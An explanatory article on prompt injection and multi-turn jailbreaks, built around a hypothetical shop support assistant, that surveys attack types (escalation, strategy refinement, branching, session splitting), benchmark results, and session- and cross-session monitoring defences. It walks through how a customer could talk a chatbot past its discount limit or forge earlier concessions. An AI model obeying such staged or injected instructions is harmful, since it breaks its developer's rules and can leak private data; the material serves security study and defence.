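# Chained Jailbreaks and Data Exfiltration Through Prompts: How They Work and How Developers Design Against Them

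## Prompts, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one fragment at a time. Developers build these models into ordinary software to summarise long email threads, chat with a shop's customers or draft helpdesk replies. Each of these is a GenAI feature, a part of a software product that sends text to a generative model and uses the output.

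Attackers target generative AI features in two main ways. A jailbreak is input a user writes to get the model to do something its training or the developer's rules forbid. Prompt injection uses instructions in the text a model processes to divert it from its intended task. When a third party puts those instructions in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page, the attack is called indirect prompt injection. Any of these attacks can lead to data exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it.

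In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications for the third year running. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the number of recorded incidents is still fairly low, so the ranking reflects practitioners' fears more than incident counts.

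### How a feature assembles its context

A model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next. Whatever it needs for an answer has to be in its context, which is all the text it has before it when it answers. The feature's ordinary code puts the context together for each call, usually from these parts:

- The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and comes ahead of the user's messages. It might set the tone, state the refund rules and describe the available tools.
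- The conversation so far, with the user's messages and the model's replies.
- Retrieved documents. A search step picks passages that seem relevant to the question, and the code pastes them in.
- Tool results. A tool is a function, such as an order lookup, that the model can request by writing out a call in a set format. The surrounding software runs the function, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

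The tool loop can repeat many times. By the end of a long task, most of the context may be text the developer has never seen, and some of it will be untrusted, meaning an attacker could have written or altered it.

The first features of this kind joined the instructions and the user's text into one string. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts that began in September 2022, describes a working translation service that consisted of a one-sentence English instruction followed by the user's text. Newer interfaces accept the parts separately and wrap each in role tags that label it as coming from the system, the user or a tool. Model makers train their models to give the system prompt priority over the user and to treat tool results as information, not commands. But the roles are less separate than the interface suggests. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt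 Injection as Role Confusion* that the model still receives everything as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments in which it handles text.

Ye and colleagues measured how much role tags affect a model's internal activations, using four models of between 20 and 120 billion parameters. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier to tell the roles apart from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the tags. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. The classifier still scored those messages at 76 to 88 per cent as user text, and never above 20 per cent as tool output. The phrasing of the messages, which an attacker can control, had affected the scores more than the tags had.

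The same measure correlated with whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that uses tools in a loop) send out a file, attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the classifier scored the planted command as least like user text, and 70 per cent when it scored the command as most like user text. It is still an open question whether the largest commercial models mix up roles to the same degree, and Ye and colleagues leave it to later work.

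In the same experiments, the internal signal for "system text" faded steadily with distance from the start of the context, which would explain why models give less weight to rules that come late in a long system prompt. The system prompt is also a poor place for secrets. Rehberger (2024) notes in *Trust No AI* that it sits within the same trust boundary as the user's input, and that users can often get the model to repeat it without much trouble.

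### The comparison with SQL injection

Web developers have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language most software uses to query its databases. A careless site builds a query by joining a fixed command to whatever the visitor typed into a box, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to run it. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the developer sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database engine then treats that text as data whatever it contains, so if a visitor types a command into a search box, the database searches for the text instead of running it.

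Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, and at first hoped it could be fixed the same way, by giving the model instructions in one field and data in another. A reader soon pointed out that a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 already had two such fields, and that instructions in the data field still worked. By April 2023, Willison had concluded that these "parameterised prompts" were extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to build on current model architectures.

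A database engine handles commands and values by different processes, and parameterised queries rely on that difference. A language model handles instructions and data by the same process, predicting the next token from all the tokens so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. Training a model to favour the developer's instructions, or marking out the data with special formatting, changes how likely an injected instruction is to work but does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data.

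David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely prevented. That seems a fair reading of the present architecture, though not a proven one. Ye and colleagues treat clean internal separation of roles as an open research problem for model design and training, and someone may yet solve it. Whether the problem is unsolvable or only unsolved hardly matters to a developer with a release date. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, still called prompt injection an unsolved problem, in a statement that Willison quotes.

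Prompt injection also differs from SQL injection in its consequences. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) found that damage from SQL injection mostly stays within the database, while an injected prompt can reach anything the application has permission to access. The same injected prompt may also fail on one run and succeed on the next, so a single failed attack in testing is weak evidence of safety.

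David C therefore suggests another comparison, the confused deputy, an old security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and so recommends that developers focus on limiting what it has the power to do. If the remaining risk is too high for the system, David C adds, it may not be a good use for a language model.

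### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get around the developer's rules. This usually harms the company, which may be embarrassed by a screenshot or have to honour a promise that its chatbot had no authority to make. In worse cases, the user goes on to hurt third parties with the model's help.

In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions meant to produce a large discount at the dealer's expense.

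In indirect prompt injection, the attacker may have no account and no access to the product, and works against the user, the company or both. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds text that human readers won't see, telling the model to approve the application, and the employer gets a corrupted ranking even though no one at the company typed anything unusual. In other products the attack harms the user, whose mailbox or files the model can read. Brodt and colleagues point out that the attack also scales in a way that a jailbreak doesn't, since one poisoned web page can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

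Researchers define "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use "prompt injection" for both direct and indirect attacks. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's text imitates a more privileged role. For Willison (2024), jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. On that definition, a customer who talks a shop's chatbot out of its refund rules has carried out a prompt injection. Brodt and colleagues would call the same act a jailbreak, because their definition covers limits imposed by the system prompt as well as those that come from training. The broader sense of "jailbreak" is more useful for product developers, because the shop loses the same money whether the rule came from the system prompt or from training.

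Confusing jailbreaks with prompt injection causes problems when developers buy or compare defences. A success rate for "prompt injection" may cover attacks by hostile users, hostile third parties or both. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may catch someone coaxing a model towards a forbidden topic but miss an email that asks the assistant to forward the latest sales figures. The email's request looks ordinary, but it comes from someone who shouldn't be giving the assistant instructions.

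### Early history

According to Rehberger, the company Preamble found the weakness in GPT-3 and reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022. It became widely known that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter and Willison gave the attack its name. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, November 2022) studied two attacks on GPT-3, goal hijacking (replacing the developer's task with another) and prompt leaking (getting the model to reveal its instructions), and showed that simple handwritten inputs were enough for both. All of this work assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, February 2023) dropped that assumption and introduced indirect prompt injection. It showed, for instance, that text on a web page open beside Microsoft's Bing Chat could steer the chatbot, even if the user couldn't see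 the text. It also listed other ways in: pages that a search would retrieve, emails that an assistant would process, code that a programming assistant would read, and text that users could be fooled into pasting themselves. This list is still much more relevant than the models in these papers, which are long obsolete.

### A support assistant

Suppose an online shop adds a support assistant to its helpdesk. When an email arrives, the assistant reads it, looks up the order and drafts a reply, which a member of staff checks and sends. The assistant has three tools: one finds orders by order number or email address, one searches the shop's help articles, and one saves a draft to the support ticket. A small team could build it in a few days.

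What matters for security is where each part of its context comes from.

| Part of the context | Who could have written it |
|---|---|
| System prompt, with tone, refund limits and tool descriptions | The shop's developers |
| The email and its thread, including attachments and forwarded text | Anyone with an email address |
| Order records | The shop's systems, and customers, who fill in names, delivery notes and gift messages |
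| Help articles and the refund policy | The shop's staff |
| Tracking updates | The courier, or anyone who can alter the courier's records |

Order records can contain untrusted text because the delivery note is a free-text box on a public website. Developers are most likely to get this row wrong, since the records come from the shop's own database through the shop's own tool and therefore seem trustworthy.

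The assistant can also access private data: names, home addresses, purchases and past correspondence. In a simple first version, the lookup tool uses the shop's own database access and returns any order the model looks up, whoever wrote the email. This makes the assistant a textbook deputy, because it has privileges that the people writing to it lack.

In this design, someone who emails the assistant can be either its user or a third party. A customer who argues with the assistant about their own order is its user, and if they get it to exceed the refund limit, they have jailbroken it. Someone who emails the same mailbox to extract another customer's address is a third party to both that customer and the employee who opens the ticket, so their email is an indirect prompt injection. Both emails arrive by the same route and may look similar. The code that assembles the context can't tell them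 apart, so it is safest to treat the body of every email as untrusted text.

The risk grows if the shop later gives the assistant a memory so that it can recall a customer's earlier complaints. An instruction that arrives in one email may then take effect in an unrelated conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers, describes attacks that take effect weeks after they are planted, with nothing unusual visible at either time.

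An injection against the support assistant may also need to work as a jailbreak. Putting an instruction in an email only gets it into the model's context. Brodt and colleagues observe that this may be enough if the instruction asks for something the model would do anyway, such as an order lookup, but an instruction the model would refuse has to get past the same refusals and filters as a jailbreak. Reaching the data may also take several steps, each of which resembles the assistant's normal work. For example, the assistant might look up a customer's order, then look up the address, and then write a draft that carries the address out of the shop.

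## How a jailbreak is spread over several messages

A multi-turn jailbreak spreads its aim over several messages or sessions, so that no single message shows all of it. People want a chatbot to keep track of the conversation and build on what came before, and the jailbreak exploits this. A support assistant can easily recognise and refuse an outright request for a discount it may not give. But if the customer first uses three emails to establish that the discount would be fair, the request in the fourth can look like a formality.

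### The attack as a loop

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, describe these attacks as a loop. Their attacker can't see the system prompt, the model's internals or any safety filter, and has only the model's replies to go on. Each turn t has four steps:

1. The attacker sends a message, q_t.
2. The model answers with r_t. The answer depends on the new message and on the history H_(t-1), which holds every earlier message and answer. In symbols, r_t = M(q_t | H_(t-1)), where M is the model.
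3. A judge scores the answer against the attacker's goal, x, which gives the score e_t = E(r_t, x).
4. The new message and answer join the history. The attacker looks at the history and the score, and then continues to the next message, revises the one that just failed, restarts from an earlier point or stops.

The judge in step 3 is used by the attacker, or by the researcher running the experiment, and is separate from any monitoring by the shop. It can be a person reading the reply, a yes-or-no classifier, or a second language model that scores the reply from 1 to 5. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count an attack as successful at the first turn where the score reaches a chosen threshold, and as failed if that doesn't happen within N turns.

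Suppose the support assistant may offer up to 10 per cent off after a late delivery, and a customer wants 40 per cent off. For simplicity, suppose also that staff send every draft the assistant writes unchanged. The customer acts as the judge and only has to check each reply for an offer above 10 per cent.

At turn 1, the customer asks how the shop makes up for late deliveries, and the assistant explains the policy. The score is low, but nothing has gone wrong, so the customer continues. At turn 2, the customer describes a birthday that the late parcel spoiled and asks whether the usual remedy covers a case like that. The assistant sympathizes and concedes that it may not. At turn 3, the customer asks for 40 per cent, and the assistant refuses and restates the limit. The customer then revises the message to ask what a fair gesture would generally be after a spoiled birthday, and this time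 the assistant mentions a figure as an illustration. At turn 4, the customer asks the assistant to confirm that figure for the order. If the assistant confirms it in its draft, the score passes the threshold and the attack succeeds. If the assistant keeps refusing, the customer can restart with a new email or give up.

The message at turn 4 would achieve nothing on its own, because there would be no figure to confirm. It depends on the earlier messages, which a filter doesn't take into account if it checks each email separately.

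An attacker can also start over after a refusal. In a laboratory, the attack software can roll the conversation back to a point before the refusal. A customer can't recall an email, but can open a new thread. If the shop's code builds the context from one thread at a time, the model's context won't include the earlier refusal.

### Four ways to spread the aim

Li and colleagues reviewed 45 published multi-turn attack methods and sorted them into four types by how the attacker organises the harmful intent. Many methods belong to more than one type.

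In a dialogue-escalation attack, the attacker words each message to change how the model will interpret the next one. The discount conversation above works this way. Some methods move from mild requests to stronger ones. Others build a misleading context, for example through an analogy, or split the goal into small questions whose combined answers achieve it.

A strategy-refinement attack keeps the goal fixed and changes the plan. A customer who wants a discount, for example, might appeal to sympathy, then mention their loyalty, then cite a competitor's price, and drop whichever approach met the firmest refusal. The simplest version of the attack follows a schedule written in advance. In more elaborate versions, a program chooses among plans by their scores, or a second language model uses the replies to choose the next plan.

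Trajectory-branching attacks run several related conversations and use what happens in one to steer the others. The customer could write from five addresses, drop the threads that were flatly refused, and copy any wording that had softened a reply into the rest. Five unrelated attempts wouldn't count as branching, because none would use what happened in the others.

A session-splitting attack divides the goal across several conversations. Each conversation yields a part that looks harmless, and the attacker combines the parts elsewhere. For example, an attacker might get a 10 per cent voucher for a late parcel in one email thread, a voucher for damaged packaging in another, and a loyalty voucher in a third. Each voucher is within the assistant's limit, but if the checkout accepts all three on one order, the attacker gets a larger discount than the assistant could have offered, even though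 no conversation contains a forbidden promise.

The more widely an attacker spreads the goal, the more messages or conversations a monitor has to read together to notice it. There is little research on the wider forms. Of the 45 methods, eight use branching and three split the goal across sessions. Li and colleagues analysed these two types but did not test them, because they found no implementations suited to controlled experiments. All of their measurements concern escalation and refinement.

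The best-known escalation attack is Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers introduced in April 2024. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes how the attacker starts with a general question and then asks for a little more each time, referring back to the model's own replies. The attack worked on the chatbots of the time, including ChatGPT, Gemini Ultra and Llama-3 70B. At the USENIX Security conference, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2025) reported that an automated version performed 29 to 61 per cent better than other leading techniques on GPT-4, and 49 to 71 per cent better on Gemini Pro. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use Crescendo as a baseline. Li and colleagues class it as both escalation and refinement.

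### Why models go along

Researchers have offered several explanations for why a model grants a request in the fifth message that it would have refused in the first. The earlier messages may establish a framing that makes the final request look legitimate. The model may rely on its own earlier answers, so granting a small request makes it more likely to grant a larger one. Or safety training may be at fault, because it has concentrated on single messages with an obvious aim and may not prepare a model for a gradual approach.

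*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on all three. It studies Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and a version that other researchers had hardened using circuit breakers. This training changes the model's internal activations on harmful material so that it breaks off instead of completing the answer.

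To test the effect of framing, researchers trained a classifier on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single exchanges to tell the two kinds of answer apart by the model's activations. It was right more than 99 per cent of the time on single exchanges it hadn't seen. The researchers then took the final, forbidden answers from five successful Crescendo conversations and varied how much of the conversation came before them, keeping the answers word for word the same. As the history grew, the classifier marked a smaller share of each answer as harmful, and the share usually dropped sharply once a single earlier exchange was included. With the whole conversation in place, the activations looked more like those for harmless answers.

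This fits the framing explanation, and Bullwinkel and colleagues call it a possible account of how Crescendo works. It isn't proof, because the test covered only five conversations with one small model. The classifier was also trained only on single exchanges, so long conversations may have skewed its results for reasons unrelated to harm.

There is less support for the idea that models tend to stay consistent with their own earlier answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted each conversation into a single user message, which removed the markers that labelled the earlier answers as the model's own. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the jailbreak generally still worked. The content of the earlier answers may well have mattered, but who appeared to have written them made almost no difference. Ye and colleagues similarly found that role tags affect a model less than the wording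 does.

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't consider the single-message version a practical attack, since the attacker would have to write the model's harmful answers first. The support assistant lacks that protection, because a customer needs no special knowledge to invent an earlier reply in which the shop agreed to 40 per cent, and can edit the quoted text in an email thread to include it. The invented concession may work as well as a real one unless the code takes past replies from the shop's own records.

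The best-supported explanation is the mismatch with safety training, at least for circuit breakers, the one defence that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined. In its developers' tests, the method cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to an average of 3.8 per cent. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran 20 automated Crescendo attacks for each of ten goals against the hardened model, with up to ten turns and ten chances to backtrack, and a scoring model counted 54.2 per cent of them as successful. The scoring model's judgements didn't always match the researchers' definition of success, so scoring errors could explain part of the gap. For the same reason, they carried out the five conversations for closer study by hand.

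### How budgets and judges change the results

Researchers who introduce an attack usually report its attack success rate, which here means the share of harmful goals for which a judge accepts an answer. They also choose the judge, the number of turns and the number of retries, so it is hard to compare figures for different attacks. Zhang and colleagues reran Crescendo and four other attacks under the same conditions. Three of them, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door and ActorBreaker, plan a sequence of messages in advance and revise those that fail. The fourth, X-Teaming, uses several cooperating models to plan the attack and adjust it along the way.

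The goals were 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard test set, and the targets were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B. Under the original conditions, each attack used the settings from its own literature and had up to 50 exchanges with the model, and a single judge assessed the answers. Under the strict conditions, each attack had at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts, and an answer counted as a success only if three different judges agreed. The table gives the success rates on the two OpenAI models, in per cent.

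| Attack | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, strict | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 44.7 | 81.1 | 11.3 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 59.8 | 56.6 | 25.2 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 17.6 | 71.1 | 7.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 67.3 | 24.1 | 18.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 19.5 | 35.2 | 10.7 |

Crescendo, the oldest and simplest of the well-known attacks, rose from fourth place to first on GPT-4o and from last to second on GPT-5. It also came first on both Llama models. Foot-in-the-Door, which had looked strong on both OpenAI models, fell to last place on each.

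The attacks' success rates fell for different reasons. ActorBreaker normally starts again with a new approach when one fails, and the smaller budget alone cut its success rate on GPT-4o from 65 to 31 per cent. Foot-in-the-Door lost only about 7 points to the smaller budget. With its full budget restored, requiring all three judges to agree cut its success rate from 87 to 18 per cent, because its usual judge had accepted many answers that the others rejected. A claim that an attack "breaks GPT-5 81 per cent of the time" is therefore of little use to a developer who doesn't know the budget and the judge.

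Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of an attack matter most by replacing one part of Crescendo at a time with its counterpart from another attack. Changing the part that writes the messages affected success the most. Changing the rules for repairing a failed message, or for deciding when to retry or restart, had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the model's last reply, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may explain why these attacks succeed more often than those that plan their messages beforehand.

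Having many strategies matters less than it might seem. Crescendo uses one fixed strategy, but random variation in its wording leads to a different conversation on each run. Over repeated runs, with the other parts of the attack held equal, it did about as well as X-Teaming did with a new strategy every time, and it reached most of that success rate in fewer runs.

To check these results, the researchers combined Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's rules for repair and control. The combined attack succeeded more often than either original attack on 19 of 21 models. Its success rate was 99 per cent on Ministral 3 8B, 64 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro and 39 per cent on GPT-5. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on which Crescendo alone did better, at 31 and 21 per cent respectively. These figures depend on one judge, and all 21 models are older than the strongest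 models of late 2026, so the figures don't measure the current level of risk.

They may also be a poor guide to how well a model enforces a shop's own rules. HarmBench consists of requests that model makers train their models to refuse. A discount limit appears only in the system prompt, and the model has not been trained to refuse requests that exceed it. None of the experiments described here measured how well such a rule holds up over several messages.

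### Length, repetition and order

A multi-turn attack contains more text and more attempts than a single message, so it might succeed for that reason alone. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The first experiment compared gradual escalation with plain persistence, giving each attacker up to ten turns. One attacker repeated the forbidden request with small changes each time the model refused. The other used Foot-in-the-Door to approach the same request from safe, related topics. Persistence barely improved on asking once, while escalation succeeded far more often. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 12 per cent for a single direct request, 18 per cent for persistence and 71 per cent for escalation. On Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 5, 9 and 44 per cent, and Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern.

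The direction of this result is clear, but its size is uncertain because GPT-4o was the only judge. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Foot-in-the-Door's results depended more on the choice of judge than any other attack's did. Persistence is also an odd way to add length, because it fills the history with refusals, which may make the model more likely to refuse again.

The other comparison avoids that problem. Li and colleagues kept the number of turns constant and changed the questions that came before the final request. The questions rose steadily in severity, stayed mild or came in random order. On Llama-3, the attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time with rising severity, 46 per cent with mild questions and 48 per cent with random order. On Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 72, 48 and 66 per cent.

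Li and colleagues conclude that the rising order worked best on every model, but in their results it tied with mild questions on two Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral. They also credit the mild questions themselves with a 46-point gain on Llama-3. On some models, order made a large difference on top of whatever effect the added context had. All seven models in this comparison are small and old.

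The most effective pace of escalation also varied by model. An even climb worked best on average across the seven models, with a final success rate of 90 per cent. On Llama-3, it reached only 68 per cent, while a conversation that levelled off early and escalated sharply at the end reached 96 per cent. A monitor designed to detect a steady rise could miss the second pattern.

Attacks also succeeded more often when they made more use of the model's replies. Li and colleagues tested three versions of X-Teaming, each limited to seven turns. The first followed a single plan, the second chose among several plans by their scores, and the third had a language model read the whole conversation and revise the plan. The success rate rose with each version on all four targets. On GPT-4o it rose from 54 to 64 to 82 per cent, and on Gemini 3.1 Flash from 27 to 34 to 47 per cent. The versions differed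 in several respects, so it isn't clear which change was responsible.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) appears to support a simpler view, that attacks with more turns succeed more often. It compares its 10,389 scripted conversations, each containing two to six attacker messages, with single-message attacks that had the same goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the number of turns increased. In the categories where single messages had done worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by as much as 44.8 percentage points.

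However, the comparison is biased towards the conversations, because Song and colleagues kept only those that succeeded in at least three-quarters of their trials across several models and judges, and the single messages came from a different generator. In a smaller test, they wrote conversations for 50 new goals without retraining their attack generator. Single messages succeeded on 8 to 14 per cent of these goals, depending on the model, compared with 15 to 21 per cent for conversations of two to six turns and 15 to 18 per cent for those of seven to ten. Using several messages helped somewhat, but going past six added almost nothing. The targets were three small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

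MultiBreak's main success rates also depend heavily on which model judges the conversations. For a small version of DeepSeek-R1, Llama Guard rated 83 per cent of the conversations as successful jailbreaks, while GPT-4o-mini rated 27 per cent as successful. Neither figure is reliable, because when people checked a sample of that model's answers, Llama Guard had flagged 60 per cent of the harmless ones as harmful, and GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the human verdict only 13 per cent of the time.

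Because the conversations are scripts, they can't adapt to the model's replies, which may make them easier to stop. A filter called NBF, which tracks the course of a dialogue, cut MultiBreak's success rate on GPT-4.1-mini from 71 to 19 per cent. Zhang and colleagues tested the same filter on GPT-4o against their combined attack, which adapts each message to the model's previous reply, and the attack still succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the models and judges differed, but it is a reason to distrust a defence that has been tested only against scripts.

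### How much of the conversation an attack needs

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (October 2026), Wei, Lee and Erichson tested the role of length more directly. They deleted the earliest messages from attacks that had already succeeded, then sent the remaining messages, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the model wrote fresh answers. If a shortened attack reached the same score as the original, it hadn't needed the deleted messages.

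They call the smallest sufficient number of messages the effective horizon. Let v_j be the score that the original attack reached at turn j, and let w_k be the score after a replay of only the last k messages up to that turn. Then

H_eff = min { k : w_k ≥ v_j − ε }

where ε is the largest drop in score that still counts as a recovery. If an attack took five messages and the last two are enough, the effective horizon is 2, or 0.4 of the original length.

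Wei and colleagues measured the effective horizon of X-Teaming attacks on Llama-3.3-70B and of TROJail attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. TROJail trains a language model to carry out the attack. Among successful attacks of three or more turns, the effective horizon averaged 50% to 60% of the original length. For 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks, it averaged 51%, or between two and three messages. More than half of the two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone.

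These results are evidence against the idea that a conversation's length alone weakens a model's refusals. They also suggest that the attack doesn't depend strongly on particular earlier answers, since the model wrote new ones in every replay. The true horizons may be a little longer than the averages, because a model's answers vary from run to run and the method keeps the shortest replay that succeeds, even if it succeeded by chance. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays to get steadier estimates.

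A message that an attack no longer needs may have helped the attacker find the messages it does need. Wei and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained attacker models with TROJail, which normally gives every message in a successful attack equal credit for the outcome. When they gave no credit to messages before the effective horizon, the trained attackers did worse in four of nine settings. When they gave those messages a small share of the credit, the attackers improved in all nine, by 6.9 points on average.

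Extra conversation history could make an attack less likely to succeed. Wei and colleagues ran X-Teaming and ActorBreaker on 159 HarmBench goals for five turns, then gave the failed attacks five more turns. They compared three ways of continuing: from the end of the whole conversation, from its highest-scoring point with all the history before it, and from that same point with only the messages needed to recover its score. The shortest history gave the best results for both attacks on all six models. With X-Teaming against GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate was 14 per cent after the first five turns. It rose to 22 per cent when the attack continued from the whole conversation, 25 per cent from the best point with its full history, and 34 per cent with the shortened history. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rate rose from 47 per cent to 55 per cent with either of the first two methods and to 64 per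 cent with the shortened history.

The shortened version had the advantage of extra replays against the model, which are needed to find the right messages to keep, but the longer histories gave the attacker no benefit large enough to offset this. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash are newer than the models in most of the other experiments, although neither is among the strongest of late 2026. They were harder to jailbreak than Llama-3.3-70B, on which the same attack reached an 81 per cent success rate in its first five turns, but the attack still succeeded on both in a substantial share of cases.

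A successful conversation may therefore be much easier to repeat than it was to find. In the example of the shop discount, the general question about a fair gesture and the request to confirm the figure might work without the earlier emails. A customer who needed a dozen attempts to find those two messages could post them on a forum for others to use. A cap on the length of each conversation would slow the search, but it wouldn't stop anyone who already had the two messages.

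## Detecting a jailbreak that no single message reveals

In the discount example, a filter that reads only the customer's last email finds nothing to block. How much a monitor can catch depends on whether it reads a single turn, a whole session or several linked sessions together.

A turn-level monitor checks a single message and perhaps the answer to it. It can catch an open request for something forbidden, or a draft that offers 40 per cent, but it can't detect that a mild question is the third step of an escalation.

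A session-level monitor reads the whole conversation, so it can detect gradual escalation or a customer who tries a different approach after each refusal. If the customer opens a new email thread, the monitor does not connect it to the earlier one.

A cross-session monitor links conversations that share an account, an order number or some other identifier. The shop needs these links to notice that five conversations contain variations of one request, or that it has issued vouchers for the same order in three separate conversations. Customers can carry out such attacks without special software by sending more than one email.

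### Moderation without memory

Most safety filters check each prompt and response in isolation. Rayhan and Jahan (2026), in *Transient Turn Injection*, tested an attack that exploits this. A language model acts as the attacker. It sends the target a question, uses the answer to write a follow-up, and sends that in a new conversation, repeating the process for up to nine follow-ups. Neither the target nor the filter has access to the earlier exchanges, but the attacker does, and it can work what it has learned into a question that makes sense on its own.

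A customer could do the same to the support assistant by hand. They could send one email asking how the shop compensates for late parcels, a second in a new thread asking how managers handle exceptions, and a third describing a case that fits the exception exactly. Each email looks like a first contact from someone who knows the policy well. If the filter blocks one, the customer can reword it and try again, and the filter won't connect the new version to the blocked one.

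Rayhan and Jahan ran the attack on 13 models, with 50 starting prompts for each. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite each gave unsafe answers for 40 per cent of the prompts, GPT-4o for 8 per cent and Claude 3.5 Haiku for 2 per cent. The fees for all 13 models came to $5.38. Each prompt accounts for two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The models are also old, and an automated classifier decided which answers were unsafe. The weakness doesn't depend on those figures, because a filter that checks one exchange at a time never receives the evidence that connects it to the others.

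Rayhan and Jahan recommend session-level moderation, risk scores for each account, rate limits and bans. Session-level moderation would do little against this attack because each session consists of one exchange. The account-level measures are better suited to it, although an attacker with several accounts can evade those too.

### Reading the whole conversation

The simplest session-level defence sends the full transcript to a second model and asks where the conversation is heading. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research non-profit FAR.AI, recommends that filters take the conversation history into account and that requests and answers have separate filters. An attacker can word a request in many ways but still needs particular content in the answer. For the shop's discount rule, a few lines of ordinary code can check a draft answer for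 any percentage above 10, whatever messages led to it. That check still misses vouchers that are each within the limit.

A monitor can also carry a risk score from one turn to the next, so that earlier suspicion affects how it treats a borderline message. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, combine all three ideas in a defence that needs no retraining of the model. It has four parts:

1. One prompt rates the current message from 1 to 5 for risk. Call this R.
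2. Another reads the conversation history and judges whether it shows malicious intent.
3. A third judges whether the model's answer might help someone do harm.
4. A formula combines the current rating with the history and answer judgements from the previous turn.

The formula is

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × Ω, with Ω = √(αh² + βa²)

Here h is the history signal, a is the answer signal, and α and β are their weights. Each signal is zero if the previous turn raised no concern and a fixed positive number if it did. The bracketed term falls from 1 to 0 as R rises from 1 to 5, so past suspicion counts most when the current message looks innocent. If F has not fallen over three consecutive turns, the defence adds a small penalty. It answers normally if the score is 2 or less, answers cautiously if the score is above 2 and up to 3.5, and refuses if the score is higher.

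Suppose a message gets a rating of 3. With a clean history, F is 3 and the customer gets a cautious answer. If the earlier signals give Ω a value of 2 (an illustrative value), F is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and the assistant refuses the same message. After one refusal, it also refuses every later message in that conversation.

Ma and colleagues tested the defence on two small open models, mainly against X-Teaming. For comparison, they ran PROACT and SAGE, two defences designed for single messages, separately on every turn. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench goals on which X-Teaming succeeded and the percentage of harmless XSTest questions that the models refused. The XSTest questions are worded to look dangerous.

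| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | Qwen2.5-7B, harmless refused | Llama-3-8B, attack success | Llama-3-8B, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9.6 | 86.7 | 16.0 |
| PROACT | 63.5 | 19.7 | 47.4 | 16.8 |
| SAGE | 86.2 | 61.2 | 17.5 | 99.6 |
| THRD | 4.0 | 12.4 | 1.6 | 18.8 |

The advantage was much smaller against Tempest, an attack that explores many branches of a conversation. All three defences cut its success rate to below 7 per cent, so reading each turn separately was nearly enough.

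In further tests on Llama-3-8B, removing the history check raised X-Teaming's success rate from 1.6 to 26 per cent, removing the answer check raised it to 17 per cent, and removing the permanent refusal raised it to only 5 per cent. Shuffling the earlier turns had little effect, raising Tempest's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.7 to 1.3 per cent. Most of the useful evidence was apparently in the content of the earlier messages rather than their order.

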